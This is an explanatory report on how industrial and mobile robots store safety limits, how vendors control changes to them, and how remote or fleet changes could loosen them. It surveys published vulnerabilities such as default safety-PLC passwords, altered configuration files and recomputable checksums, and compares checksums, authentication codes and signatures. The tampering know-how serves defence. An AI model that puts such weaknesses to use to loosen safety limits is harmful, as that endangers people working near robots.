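# Remote changes to robot safety settings, and whether a fleet update could loosen them on every robot

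## What a robot's safety settings are and why changing them matters

Robot safety settings are stored values that limit how fast a robot may move, how hard it may push and where it may go while people are nearby. The robot's safety controller compares its motion with these values and stops it when it exceeds one of them. The right values differ from site to site. An arm can run faster when stacking boxes behind a fence than when handing parts to a worker, so somebody has to enter the values for each installation and may later have good reason to change them. Because the limits are stored as data, anyone who can rewrite that data can loosen them without breaking anything.

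This matters more now that manufacturers and operators use shared servers and credentials (a fleet channel) to send software, and lately AI models, to many robots. If the same channel can also change safety settings, one mistaken or malicious update could loosen them on a whole fleet. Whether the channel can do so depends on design details that vary between makers, starting with how each robot separates the computer that moves it from the one that stops it.

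### Main controller and safety controller

The main controller is a general-purpose computer. It runs the application, plans the robot's path, sends targets to the motors and usually holds the network connection. If an AI model commands the robot, its commands pass through this controller. The safety controller has a much narrower job, and the manufacturer builds it to a certified level of reliability.

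ABB's *Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the robot maker's manual for its current safety controller, describes how that controller supervises the robot. The main controller calculates a target position for each motor and sends it to the drives and the safety controller at the same time. The drives report where the motors actually are, and the safety controller compares the two positions. A gap larger than a permitted lag means that the drives are not following their commands. The safety controller also compares the robot's position and speed with limits that an authorised person, the "Safety User", has configured. Two processors run this check in parallel. When a value falls outside its limit, the robot stops or the safety controller sends a warning signal to other equipment, depending on the configuration. The safety controller also supervises the stop. In a controlled stop, the motors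 slow the arm along its planned path. If the arm slows too gradually, the safety controller cuts the power and the mechanical brakes close.

This procedure does not depend on why the robot is moving. A limit of 1.5 m/s holds whether the command came from a program written by an engineer, a neural network, or a main controller that an intruder has taken over. ABB's *SafeMove2* (2017), a slide deck on an earlier release, lists independence from the application on the main computer as a feature. The safety controller and the main computer are separate in function more than in location. In the same slides, the safety hardware is a small board that plugs into the main computer, replacing a bulkier separate unit, and in the 2025 manual, the measured motor positions reach the safety controller through the main computer. Wheeled robots have a similar split. In MiR's (2020) technical guide to its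 MiR250 transport robot, a navigation and control system handles the route, and a separate safety system monitors the surroundings and stops the robot.

This arrangement matters a good deal for robots that AI models command. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in AI systems with physical bodies, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out that filters on a model's text do not check whether an action respects physical constraints, and that an instruction with no harmful wording can still lead to a dangerous movement. They argue for checks and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands as they are executed. Safety controllers are the established way to do this in industry, but they cover only what they measure. An arm moving a blade slowly could injure someone while staying within every speed limit. ABB's manual accordingly describes the safety controller as one component of a robot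 cell, alongside equipment such as light barriers that detect people.

### What the settings contain

A robot's safety configuration is the full set of safety parameters loaded on it. *Robot limiting parameters*, a page in Hyundai Robotics' online manual, gives typical values for an arm meant to share space with people. "Tool" here means the tool centre point, the working tip of whatever the arm carries.

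| Parameter | Default | Permitted range |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 1,500 mm/s | 1–5,000 mm/s |
| Force at the tool | 150 N | 50–1,000 N |
| Mechanical power | 350 W | 80–1,000 W |
| Momentum, without payload | 50 kg·m/s | 50–1,000 kg·m/s |
| Collision-detection sensitivity | 100% | 0–200% |
| Speed in reduced mode, as a share of the set speed | 20% | not given |

The right-hand column shows that a person with access to this menu can raise the speed limit to more than three times its default, the force limit to almost seven times and the momentum limit to twenty times, all with valid entries. The ranges need to be wide because the same arm may work beside people at one site and behind a fence at another. A range check in the software therefore cannot separate a justified 3,000 mm/s from a dangerous one, because the difference depends on the robot's surroundings.

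Other makers limit much the same quantities. Doosan Robotics' *Safety-rated Monitoring Function* includes tool speed, tool force, momentum and power. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* adds the speed and force of the elbow, and the time and distance the arm may take to stop. A stopping limit also restricts speed. If the stopping time is set to 300 ms, the arm may not move so fast that it would need longer than that to stop. Universal Robots' arms have two sets of limits, normal and reduced. They switch to the reduced set when the tool crosses a virtual plane that the integrator has defined or when an external input triggers the change.

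A safety configuration contains maximum values, the shapes of forbidden and slow zones, the dimensions of each tool and the assignment of input signals to safety functions. Moving a zone boundary by half a metre or tying a speed limit to the wrong input can put a person in danger just as raising a maximum value can. Some settings relax the supervision on purpose. ABB's manual describes a tolerance for work in which the arm must press against something, such as a tool change, and warns that the area where it applies is then safe for machinery but not for people. Another option, intended for robot models that the product cannot supervise, removes an arm from supervision entirely, so the arm behaves as if it had no safety module.

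On a wheeled robot, the central safety device is usually a laser scanner, and its key settings are the protective fields, the areas where any detected object makes the robot stop. MiR's page for the MiR250 lists the scanner's configuration as a separate named file, next to the robot's software version. According to specifications from MiR (2024), the robot needs a corridor 1,450 mm wide with the default footprint and scanner configuration, but only 900 mm with a smaller footprint and the protective fields muted, meaning switched off for a stretch of the route. A warehouse with narrow aisles therefore has a legitimate commercial reason to loosen the settings, even when no attacker is involved.

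### Failure, replacement and changed settings

A robot can lose the protection of its safety controller when a component fails. Engineers have worked on this problem for decades and can quantify the risk. ABB's design meets Category 3 of ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related controls. Category 3 requires that no single fault disable a safety function. Doosan gives a failure rate of 1.78 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for its tool-speed limit, or about one failure in 640 years of continuous running.

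A faulty or hostile firmware update may also replace the program inside the safety controller. The controller then no longer runs the code that the certifier examined, and it might not compare speeds with limits at all.

A robot can also become unsafe because somebody changes its settings, even though the safety controller still works exactly as its designers intended. The hardware is sound, the code is the certified code, and self-tests pass, but the robot reliably stops at a limit that is wrong for the place where it stands. The rest of this report is about this case. Doosan's failure rate doesn't apply to it, because nothing has failed. Universal Robots' *Safety Menu Settings* gives a general warning that parameters that differ from those in the risk assessment can leave hazards in place or risks insufficiently reduced.

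### What widening one limit does

An illustrative calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a robot needs 0.2 seconds to react once its scanner detects something, and then brakes at 2 m/s². During the reaction time it travels on at full speed, and then it slows to a halt, so the stopping distance is

d = v·t + v²/(2a)

where v is the speed, t the reaction time and a the braking deceleration. At 0.25 m/s, which is ABB's ceiling for tool speed when a person steers the arm by hand control, the distance is 0.05 m of reaction plus about 0.016 m of braking, or about 0.07 m. At 1.5 m/s, Hyundai's default, it is 0.30 m plus 0.56 m, or about 0.86 m. The speed has risen sixfold and the stopping distance thirteenfold, because the braking term grows with the square of the speed.

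Suppose the integrator, the firm that installed the robot for this task, sized the protective field for the lower speed and rounded it up to 0.1 m. Somebody later raises the speed limit to 1.5 m/s but leaves the field unchanged. The robot now crosses 0.1 m in less than 0.07 seconds, much less than its reaction time. Even though the scanner detects a person standing in the robot's path and the safety controller orders the stop on time, the robot hits the person at full speed before the brakes begin to act, with 36 times the kinetic energy that the integrator allowed for.

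Real calculations require more separation because they also account for people moving. The robot in the example takes about 0.33 seconds to stop from the lower speed and 0.95 seconds from the higher one. Somebody walking towards it at 1.6 m/s covers about half a metre in the first interval and a metre and a half in the second, so the separation needed grows from about 0.6 m to about 2.4 m. Fraunhofer's *User Manual SSMPlugin* (2022) describes the German research organisation's planning tool for designers of industrial robot cells, which calculates the minimum separation distance under ISO/TS 15066, the technical specification for robots that share space with people. Planners do this calculation early to help decide where the scanner, fence and workbench go, and a later change to the speed limit does not move any of them. On many wheeled robots the scanner switches to longer fields as the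 speed rises, which would prevent the mismatch in the example, but the pairing of fields with speeds is also a setting.

Raising a robot's speed limit does not necessarily make it move faster, because the main controller still has to command the extra speed. If the program asks for 0.25 m/s, the robot will move at 0.25 m/s under either limit, and the higher limit has no effect until a new program or AI model asks for more. On some robots, though, a changed safety setting can directly change the motion. ABB's SafeMove Assistant reads the active safety configuration and plans the motion to fit it, by default at 96% of the supervised speed, so that the robot does not keep triggering stops. If a program asks for 1.5 m/s on an arm limited to 0.25 m/s, the arm runs at 0.24 m/s with the assistant on. If the limit is then raised to 1.5 m/s, the same unmodified program runs at 1.44 m/s. The assistant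 exists for productivity, and ABB states that it is not a safety function.

### Who may change the settings

The manufacturer builds the safety controller, writes its firmware and sets the defaults and permitted ranges. It doesn't know where each robot will be installed, so the integrator assesses the risks of the particular installation and chooses the values. The integrator then validates the settings by testing on the installed robot that each safety function works as the assessment requires. ABB's manual says to configure the functions, download the configuration to the safety controller, restart and synchronise it, check the inputs that activate each function, validate, and lock, in that order. It also warns that nobody may rely on the configuration for personal safety without adequate validation. Any later edit makes the validation out of date, because the test report then describes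 values the robot no longer uses, and nothing on the robot's exterior shows the change.

The site operator, the company that runs the robot day to day, has its own reasons to change the settings, such as moving a workbench, buying a heavier gripper or wanting a shorter cycle. ABB's manual assigns the risk assessment to "the integrator" in one place and "the user" in another, which reflects how often these are the same firm, or how easily the duty passes from one to the other over a robot's working life. Remote support also involves technicians from the manufacturer or the integrator, who connect over a network to diagnose a fault. They may understand the robot better than anyone on site, but they cannot walk round it to see who is standing nearby.

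Because so many people handle the same file, protection depends on how the robot and the organisations around it control who can change a setting, detect changes, and approve them. Doosan Robotics' *Robot limits and safety* explains that a person needs a safety password to modify a limit on Doosan's arms. The password restricts changes to people who know it, but it doesn't establish that the new value is right. A changed value can also be hard to notice, because the robot may look and behave as before for months. The person who approves a change before it takes effect may be a technician at the robot or an engineer in another country, or there may be no approver if the design doesn't require one.

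## The move from mechanical stops to protected software settings

On older industrial robots, a steel stop bolted to a joint kept the arm out of places where people worked. Anyone who wanted the arm to travel further had to walk up to it with tools and move the stop. Software limits do the same job and can also restrict speed and force, but people can change them without being near the robot. Manufacturers therefore protect the stored values with passwords, codes, tests and checksums, some of which prevent a change while others only reveal it afterwards.

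### From steel stops to software limits

ISO's *Manipulating industrial robots* (1992), the first edition of the international safety standard ISO 10218, treated the mechanical stop as the benchmark for limiting how far a joint could travel. The stop had to halt the arm at any adjusted position, even when the arm carried its rated load at full speed. A robot maker could use another method, such as limit switches combined with the robot's controller, only if it was equally safe. Commonly, cams mounted on the joint press a switch when the joint leaves its permitted range, and the switch cuts power to the motors. A technician sets the range by moving the cams, so someone has to go to the robot to widen it.

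ISO called the area inside such limits the restricted space, and required that the robot stay within it even after a foreseeable failure. Ordinary software limits could not guarantee that, because the program that moved the arm also enforced them. Some robots still have limits of this kind. Schneider Electric's *Product Overview of Mechanical Limit Stops* describes one whose software range settings are only for protecting equipment. To establish a restricted space, the customer has to order mechanical stops separately and fit them to axes 1 and 2.

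The 2006 edition of the standard allowed a robot's controller to enforce the limits in software if it met specific criteria. Fryman (2007), in *News About Changes in Robot Standards*, presented this safety-rated axis limiting to American users as a new option. Fryman, who directed standards development at the Robotic Industries Association, a US trade body, expected it to help most where the permitted space had an awkward shape. Software can follow the outline of a workbench, whereas a steel stop can only limit the swing of one joint.

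ISO's *Robots for industrial environments* (2006) defines a limiting device as one that is independent of both the program that gives the robot its capabilities and the program for its task. A separate safety controller provides that independence. Behnisch (2008), in *Safe collaboration with ABB robots*, explained that two ABB products, the Electronic Position Switch and an early version of SafeMove, used a new clause in the standard, and that robot safety functions had to reach Category 3. This category protects against component faults but not against changed settings.

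Manufacturers disagree about how far software may replace mechanical stops. Universal Robots (2019) read the clause as asking for a mechanical stop on axis 1, the joint at the base, together with one of two other methods. Yet the company relies entirely on safety-rated software limits, which it calls an acceptable alternative to stops. Its arms have a certificate of compliance with the standard, which suggests that at least some assessors accept software limits alone. Hyundai Robotics' *Axis limiting devices* describes a collaborative robot that does not support mechanical limiting devices. Epson's *Soft Axis Limiting*, however, says that robot safety standards do not allow software to replace a single-axis mechanical stop, and ABB's *Limiting devices for industrial robot cells* pairs a mechanical limit on axis 1 with electromechanical or electronic limits on further axes. On an arm without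 adjustable stops, only the stored values narrow the robot's reach, so a person who widens them can give the arm the full travel that its joints allow.

A mechanical stop ends the arm's movement at once, whereas a safety controller can only begin to brake once it detects that the arm has crossed a software limit. The arm therefore comes to rest some way past the limit. Epson tells integrators who use software limits alone to allow for this stopping distance, which they calculate from the supervised speed if a speed limit is active and otherwise from the robot's maximum speed.

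The position limit then depends on the speed limit. By the earlier stopping calculation, raising the speed from 0.25 m/s to 1.5 m/s lengthens the overrun from about 16 mm to 56 cm, not counting the reaction time. Raising the speed limit on such a robot therefore also enlarges the space the arm can reach, without any change to the zones. Some designs avoid this. On the arms in Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the joints do not pass the configured position limit, so the integrator has no stopping distance to add.

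That table cites the 2011 edition of the standard, which still allowed software limits. ISO's *Robotics* (2025), the current edition, has separate clauses on setting the parameters of safety functions and on cybersecurity. Robot makers had their own procedures for changing those parameters long before it appeared.

### Changing the limits on an ABB robot

ABB's current controllers, the OmniCore range, are a good example of how much such a procedure involves and where it could allow a remote change. A technician uses two tools: RobotStudio, a PC program that connects to the controller, and the FlexPendant, the robot's handheld control unit. ABB expects a site to configure SafeMove at the start and then leave it unchanged until the robot gets a different job.

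The procedure begins with user accounts. ABB's controllers assign permissions, called grants, to groups of users. The Safety Services grant lets a user load a safety configuration and mark it as validated, and a different grant lets a user lock it. In ABB's example of four roles, two have Safety Services but only one can lock the configuration. RobotStudio users also need grants to write to the controller and restart it remotely. ABB advises sites to withhold the safety grants and write access from ordinary operators and the default account, and to put one administrator in charge of assigning grants. That administrator's account is as sensitive as any safety setting because the administrator can give Safety Services to anyone.

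Editing in RobotStudio does not require Safety Services. Anyone can view a configuration there, or build one by drawing zones and entering limits in a 3D model of the cell, even without a robot. RobotStudio can also record the path of a simulated program and draw a zone around it. This saves time, but the zone is based on the robot's path, so the integrator still has to check it against where people stand.

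A factory with many similar robots can turn part of a configuration into a template. The engineer puts the shared elements into a "protected group", saves the group as a file and imports it on other robots. A configuration can have up to ten such groups, each with its own checksum. Despite the name, a user can still deselect a protected element and edit it, though this changes the group's checksum. Force limits are harder to copy between robots. For all but one of its models, ABB requires a technician to run a calibration routine on each robot before creating a configuration that includes force limits.

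To load the configuration, a user with Safety Services logs in from RobotStudio and writes it to the controller. RobotStudio displays a report of the settings, and the user closes it and agrees to restart the controller. After the restart, the new limits are active but untested. ABB's procedure then calls for synchronisation, in which the arm moves to a stored position so that the safety controller can confirm that it has the correct joint positions. With the software method, a person performs the synchronisation on the FlexPendant. An unsynchronised robot can move only at reduced speed.

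To validate the settings, a tester triggers each safety function and checks the response. The tester first turns off SafeMove Assistant, which keeps the robot just under its limits and so prevents the functions from triggering. To test a tool-speed limit, the tester runs a short program that commands slightly more than the permitted speed, and the robot must stop. To test a zone, the tester moves the arm across the boundary at two or more points on every side, including the top and bottom. ABB recommends doing this at the maximum allowed speed to check whether the margin covers the braking distance. To test a force limit, the tester has the arm push against a measuring device.

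ABB asks only for tests of every zone with one tool and every tool with one zone, because testing every combination would take a long time. SafeMove supports up to 16 zones and 16 tools, so this means testing at most 31 combinations instead of 256.

The tester signs for each function in the safety report, which lists the parameters, shows the robot and its zones from above, and includes the configuration's checksum. The tester compares this checksum with the one on the FlexPendant to make sure the robot is using the signed values, and ticks "Validated". The person responsible for safety then approves the validation, logs in with the locking grant and ticks "Locked".

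These two ticks record that people did their work, but the controller cannot check whether the tests were thorough or even took place. The robot can also run without them. In automatic mode with an unlocked configuration, it only displays a warning message. Locking does prevent at least one kind of change. Software add-ins can include their own safety configuration, which replaces the existing one during a certain type of restart unless the existing one is locked.

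Restoring a backup is quicker. A system backup contains the safety configuration, which a user can restore with the rest of the system or on its own through RobotStudio. ABB does not require a new validation or report after a restore, because the restored configuration is identical to the saved one. That is sound only if the robot's surroundings are also unchanged. A year-old backup may restore wider limits than the current ones, and the workbench may have moved since it was saved. ABB asks the person responsible for safety to reconsider the configuration whenever someone rebuilds the cell or replaces the tool, but the restore procedure doesn't include that review.

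A factory reset, which a user can also start from RobotStudio, clears the configuration and leaves no SafeMove functions active. When a site upgrades the robot's system software, the configuration carries over with the same checksum and the controller locks it automatically. But ABB requires a new validation after anyone installs a new version of the safety controller's software. If the upgrade includes one, the robot may show "Locked" while a validation is still due.

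| Step | From a PC | At the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Edit the configuration | Yes | Yes, on some models |
| Load it and restart | Yes | Yes, on some models |
| Synchronise | No, with the software method | Yes |
| Run the validation tests | No | Yes |
| Mark as validated, then lock | No | Yes, on the FlexPendant |
| Restore a backup | Yes | Yes |
| Reset to factory settings | Yes | Yes |

Moving a steel stop required someone to be at the robot. On OmniCore, every step that changes the limits can be done from a PC, so a remote user with the right grants can load wider limits and restart the controller. Testing and approval happen at the robot, after the new limits take effect. A technician may then go to the robot to synchronise it, but synchronisation confirms joint positions and does not show whether a limit is too high. Apart from that, the site depends on somebody noticing the restart, the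 warning or a different checksum.

### Passwords and codes at other makers

According to the *Dual Check Safety Function Operator's Manual* (2012) from FANUC, the Japanese robot maker, the controller holds two copies of the safety settings. Menus and backup files change only a working copy. The safety functions read the other copy, which users cannot edit directly and which is stored in a separate memory area with an integrity check.

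To copy new values into the protected area, a person selects "apply" on the handheld pendant and enters a four-digit code. The controller copies the values, reads them back from the protected area and displays them so that the person can check what was stored. The display can show every setting or only those changed since the last verification. The person confirms the values and switches the controller off and on again. The new values take effect only after this restart, and the person then tests the affected functions.

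Anyone can load a backup without knowing the code, but if its values differ from the active ones, the controller raises an alarm and the robot will not work until somebody with the code applies the new values. FANUC cautions that this alarm is not a safety function and that users can clear it in some situations. Even if they do, the old limits stay in force, because the new values have not reached the protected copy. This is safer than ABB's system, where a restored configuration becomes active after a restart.

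ABB's accounts have the advantage that they can distinguish one person from another. A shared code doesn't identify who entered it, and four digits allow only 10,000 combinations. FANUC does provide a master code and several local codes, so a site can let a technician apply changes to the position and speed checks without unlocking the other settings.

Universal Robots' *Safety Configuration* explains that a person can open the screen with the robot's limits but must enter the safety password to edit anything. The password unlocks all the safety settings together, and leaving the menu locks them again. On Hyundai's collaborative arms, a designated administrator must enter a password to save changes to the safety parameters, according to Hyundai Robotics' *Password setting*.

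A password protects very little if the site keeps the robot's default. FANUC and Universal Robots both print a default password in manuals anyone can find online, and FANUC tells customers to change it to keep unauthorised people out. Entering even a well-chosen password does not in itself require a person to be at the robot, whereas moving a steel stop does.

### What a checksum reveals

Passwords and grants control who may change a setting. Staff compare checksums to find out whether a setting has changed. A common checksum is the cyclic redundancy check, or CRC. The software reads the configuration data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed divisor and keeps only the remainder as the checksum. At each step of the division, it compares the two numbers bit by bit instead of subtracting them, writing 0 where the bits are equal and 1 where they differ. A 32-bit CRC has a 33-bit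 divisor and always leaves a 32-bit remainder.

A miniature version with a 3-bit remainder is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose the data is 1101 and the divisor is 1011. The software appends three zeros to the data, places the divisor under the leftmost 1 and compares the bits. It repeats this until only the last three places can still contain a 1:

1101000 → 0110000 → 0011100 → 0001010 → 0000001

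The check value is 001. If one bit flips and the data becomes 1001, the same procedure gives 110, which reveals the change. But 0110 also gives 001. There are sixteen possible 4-bit messages and only eight check values, so every message shares its check value with another, and the check cannot detect a change from one to the other.

A 32-bit check has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible remainders, so if a fault scrambles the data at random, the new remainder matches the old one about once in 4.3 billion cases. The check always catches a change confined to 32 consecutive bits. A change goes undetected only if the pattern of altered bits is an exact multiple of the divisor (by the same bitwise arithmetic), and a pattern that short never is. If the configuration stores a speed limit as a 32-bit number, for example, the check will detect any fault that alters only that number.

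These odds apply only to accidental changes. Calculating a checksum requires no secret, so a person who deliberately alters a file can also produce a matching checksum. Only a digital signature protects against this. A match shows that the settings are probably the same as when somebody recorded the value, not that the limits are right for the site. The record is therefore as important as the calculation.

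The signed report is the record for ABB's robots, while MiR publishes its checksum values. MiR's *Safety configuration file* lists five checksums each for the standard configurations of its MiR600 and MiR1350 transport robots. One covers the safety PLC, the certified controller that evaluates the robot's safety signals. The front and rear scanners have two each, one for the safety function alone and one that also includes network settings. Comparing the two presumably lets a technician tell a new network address from a changed protective field.

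For the MiR600's safety PLC, the value is the 32-bit number 0x525C8B6D. To check it, a technician joins the robot's network, opens configuration software from SICK, the scanner's manufacturer, finds the devices and reads their current values. When the software prompts for an upload to the safety PLC, MiR tells the technician to answer "No". The tool used for this routine check can apparently change the settings as well as read them. The published values identify only the standard file, so a site that has adjusted its protective fields for a narrow aisle needs its own record from the day of validation.

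People forget to compare checksums, so some systems do it automatically. In a cell with a separate safety PLC, an engineer can store an ABB robot's expected checksums in that PLC. The PLC compares them with the actual values, which it reads through a variable in RAPID, ABB's robot programming language. This catches a forgotten edit or a wrong file. It is weaker against an intruder, because RAPID programs run on the main controller, which the intruder may have taken over. ABB notes that upgrading a configuration to a newer version may change its checksum, so a mismatch can also have an innocent cause.

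FANUC's controllers have "signature numbers" that serve the same purpose, though they are not digital signatures. The controller also keeps reports of the last three sets of changes that someone verified, and a site can set it to keep more.

The German motor-drive maker SEW-EURODRIVE links the checksum to the validation status. Its *Safety parameters* describes how an engineer who downloads settings to the company's MOVISAFE safety option also generates a checksum on a part called the safety key, which ties the key to those settings. Changing any parameter clears the "validation" status, so an old approval cannot carry over to new values. However, the key doesn't stop the download, because the download also updates the key.

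Safety networks make a similar comparison when devices first connect. PROFIsafe and CIP Safety are protocols that carry stop signals and other safety data between robots, sensors and safety PLCs. With PROFIsafe, the PLC sends each device its safety parameters and a CRC, and the device recalculates the CRC before the two begin exchanging safety data. CIP Safety uses an identifier that combines a CRC and a time stamp, and a device can reject a connection if the identifier does not match its own. Rockwell Automation's *Safety I/O Configuration Signature* describes one such identifier, which combines a number for the module's configuration with the date and time when someone last applied that configuration.

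Such a check can keep a machine from starting with the wrong settings, unlike a number on a report. But it protects a robot's speed and zone limits only if the manufacturer includes them in the data the check covers.

### Keys for modes and keys for memory

The physical key on many robots usually selects an operating mode rather than protecting the safety settings. In 1992, ISO required a secured selector, such as a key switch, for any mode that suspended the safeguards, for instance when a programmer had to work near the arm. In such a mode, the robot could not run automatically and had to move at reduced speed, normally no more than 250 mm/s.

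A robot's mode selector should lock in each position, but access codes may now replace the key, according to *ISO 10218-1:2025*, an article on the current edition by ANSI, the American standards institute. ABB equips its OmniCore controllers with keyless mode selection as standard.

A mode selector, physical or not, governs how the robot may move. Removing the key in automatic mode stops people from switching to another mode, but the memory that holds the safety limits may still accept new values over the network. Some manufacturers do link safety settings to the operating mode. ABB's safety controller has a service mode that turns off all safety supervision but works only in manual mode. The controller turns supervision back on if someone switches to automatic or full-speed manual operation.

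On FANUC robots, nobody can unlock the safety menus while the pendant's enable switch is off, so a person who wants to edit them needs the pendant in hand. A backup file can still change the working copy of the settings, but the new values stay in that copy unless someone enters the code. Rockwell's safety controllers have an optional setting, described in Rockwell Automation's *Safety view parameters*, that prevents anyone from deleting the safety program's signature while the controller is in Run mode. This protects the record of the approved program during production.

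A switch that protects the settings themselves must prevent changes to them. In the strongest design, turning the switch off breaks the circuit that lets the memory store data, so no software can change a value while it is off. In a weaker design, the controller's software reads the position of a key and rejects new settings when the key is in the locked position, which works only as long as that software is sound.

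In 2017, intruders at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia used malware now known as Triton to write their own code into the plant's safety controllers. The controllers had a key switch that could have blocked this, but someone had left it in the programming position.

A write-blocking switch therefore needs an alarm or a visible signal when it is open. Someone must also visit the robot to make any legitimate change, as with the steel stop. That may be a minor burden for a single factory, but a company with robots at hundreds of sites has a strong reason to leave the switch open or to buy robots without one.

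## Security research from 2017 and the case for signatures

Without a write-blocking switch, a robot's safety settings depend on passwords and checksums for protection. Manufacturers seem to have designed these mainly to guard against accidental changes, such as a technician editing the wrong menu or a memory fault altering a value. Starting in 2017, security researchers tested them against deliberate changes.

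That year, *Exploiting Industrial Collaborative Robots*, a report from the security firm IOActive, showed that an intruder could change a collaborative robot arm's safety settings over a network, and the altered settings would still match the recorded checksum.

### Exposed settings on an ABB controller

Also in 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues described in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller* how they had taken full control over a network of an ABB IRC5, the generation before OmniCore. Their arm stood in a cage, and the whole installation cost about $75,000. They could not risk wrecking it, so they ran only the milder tests on the arm. For the destructive tests, they showed the altered files to a technician who normally operated the robot, and the technician confirmed that the changes would have damaged it.

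The team found four classes of parameter that an intruder could change:

| Parameters | What they describe | Possible effect of a wrong value |
|---|---|---|
| Control-loop tuning | How strongly each motor corrects its position | Inaccurate movement, or a joint that overshoots its boundary |
| Arm and workpiece data | Weight, shape and centre of gravity | More force than the safety limits allow |
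| Speed limits and brake settings | Top speed in manual mode, for example, and brake timing | Faster movement or different braking |
| Calibration data | The known error of each joint's sensor | Erratic or unexpected movement |

Only the speed limits and brake settings are safety settings in the usual sense, but a wrong value in any of these classes can undermine a risk assessment. A small change can also be hard to see. When the team halved one tuning value for one joint, the tool strayed from its straight path by less than 2 mm, which could ruin a workpiece but which someone watching the arm probably wouldn't notice.

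ABB had encrypted the most sensitive files, but anyone could work out the keys from the firmware, which ABB offered for download. The firmware had no digital signature, so the controller would load an altered version. The software checks on the arm's speed and position ran on the main controller, so an intruder who had taken over that computer could bypass them. The robot's safety board consisted mostly of fixed circuits and relays, which users could not reprogram.

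The researchers left out optional equipment, so their results concern settings on the main controller and do not show whether an intruder could have changed the limits in an add-on safety controller such as SafeMove.

ABB published its fixes before the paper appeared. ABB (2016) lists five flaws, including some that let an intruder run commands or code on the controller or gain access without authentication. The updates changed how the software validated messages, authenticated users and checked input. On the older 5.x software, ABB could not fully fix one flaw, which remained on the connector that service technicians use. ABB had no reports of anyone exploiting the flaws. According to Quarta and colleagues, the company patched or mitigated everything they had reported, and in the white paper *Rogue Robots* they singled it out for how readily it responded.

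These fixes closed particular routes to the configuration files. ABB's advisory does not mention signing the files, so an intruder who found another route might still have been able to alter them. Patches also reach robots slowly, because factories worry that an update will stop production or introduce new faults.

ABB told the researchers that its user accounts were more about safety than security, since they gave people different roles and kept them from making mistakes. Many robot users seem to have thought the same way. Quarta and colleagues sent a survey to 50 specialists in industry and academia and received 20 replies. More than half of the respondents did not consider an attack on a robot realistic, and 60% had customised their robots' safety measures. The researchers acknowledge that the sample is too small to generalise from, but if the 60% figure is at all typical, manufacturers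 cannot protect the settings simply by freezing them at the factory.

### Default passwords on MiR's safety controllers

The next case involved the safety controller itself. On 24 June 2020, the security firm Alias Robotics published 14 vulnerabilities in transport robots from Mobile Industrial Robots (MiR). According to the firm's timeline in *The week of Mobile Industrial Robots' bugs*, it had reported its findings to MiR on 4 May.

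One of the 14 was a default password left on the safety PLC, which stops the robot when its scanners detect somebody too close. NIST's *CVE-2020-10276* (2020), the flaw's entry in the US government's vulnerability database, notes that the password was easy to find in manuals. Anyone who had it and could reach the robot's internal network could load an altered program onto the safety PLC.

The robot would then steer normally and detect obstacles but not stop for them. NIST points out that this makes the change hard to notice before an incident. Zhu, Rass and colleagues (2021), in *An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity*, add that the emergency stop could fail too, and that such robots carry loads of up to 250 kg. Altering the program is a different problem from altering the settings, but the scanner's configuration, which includes the protective fields, could also be changed.

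Mobile Industrial Robots' advisory *PSA-007* (2021) rates the flaw's severity at 9.8 out of 10. The US cybersecurity agency, CISA, scores it at 8.8 in its advisory *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, because the agency assumes that an attacker must already be on the robot's network or an adjacent one. That access may not be hard to get. Mobile Industrial Robots warns that a separate flaw could open the internal network through the robot's wireless connection. Both scores measure the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability, but neither accounts for injury, which is the main concern with a heavy vehicle that no longer stops.

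The flaw affects robots shipped before June 2020. Robots shipped since then have a unique password for the safety PLC, which MiR supplies on paper. Owners of older robots have to change the password themselves. MiR first published its advisory in May 2021, eleven months after the disclosure. The version revised in September 2025 still lists all software versions as affected, presumably because the risk depends on the password rather than the software. An older robot whose owner missed the notice may still have the default password.

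Unique passwords make a fleet more secure, because one leaked password gives access to one robot instead of thousands. But once someone has entered the password, the safety PLC cannot distinguish the integrator's file from an intruder's.

### Checksums, authentication codes and signatures

Checksums don't solve this problem, because anyone who alters the file can also calculate a matching checksum. Even a paper record of the original checksum is weak protection if it is a CRC, because CRCs aren't designed to prevent someone from making a different file with the same checksum.

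A cryptographic hash is stronger. It is also a short number computed from a file without a secret, but for a good hash function nobody knows a practical way to produce a second file with the same value. A site can detect a deliberate change by keeping the hash of its validated configuration on paper and comparing it with one calculated by a trustworthy device. The robot cannot do this by itself, because it has no paper record and an intruder who sends it a new file can also send the matching hash. To refuse the file without human help, the robot has to check for something the intruder cannot calculate.

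One solution is a message authentication code. The sender puts the file and a secret key into a function that returns a short tag. The robot holds the same key, repeats the calculation and checks that the tags match. An intruder without the key can only guess, and a guess at a 128-bit tag succeeds about once in 3.4 × 10³⁸ attempts. A small processor can handle the calculation.

The disadvantage is that any device that can check a tag can also produce one. If a thousand robots share a key, anyone who extracts it from one discarded controller can create valid settings for all the others. Quarta and colleagues point out that used robot parts are easy to buy. Giving each robot its own key prevents this, but whoever prepares the settings must then protect a thousand secrets.

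A digital signature removes the need for a shared secret. The signer has a private key, and the robots have a public key that can check signatures but not create them. In a small example of RSA, a widely used signature method, the signer publishes the numbers 33 and 3 and keeps the number 7 private. If the hash of the configuration file is 4, the signer raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature.

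The robot receives the file and the signature. It raises the signature, 16, to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 4. It then calculates the file's hash, which is also 4, so it accepts the file. If somebody has altered the file so that its hash is 5, the signature still yields 4, and the robot rejects the file. A valid signature for the altered file would be 14, but calculating that requires the private number.

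In this example, anyone can work out the private number by factoring 33 into 3 × 11. Real RSA keys commonly use a number more than 600 digits long, and no publicly known computation has come close to factoring one that large. Real systems also use much longer hashes and pad them before signing.

| | Checksum | Message authentication code | Digital signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes it detects | Accidental ones | Accidental ones, and deliberate ones by anyone without the secret key | Accidental ones, and deliberate ones by anyone without the private key |
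| Who can produce a valid value | Anyone | Anyone with the secret key, including every device that checks it | Only the holder of the private key |
| Where the key lies | There is no key | With the sender and in every robot that checks the code | Private key with the signer, public key in the robots |
| What a dismantled robot gives away | Nothing that an intruder needs | The key for every robot that shares it | Only the public key |

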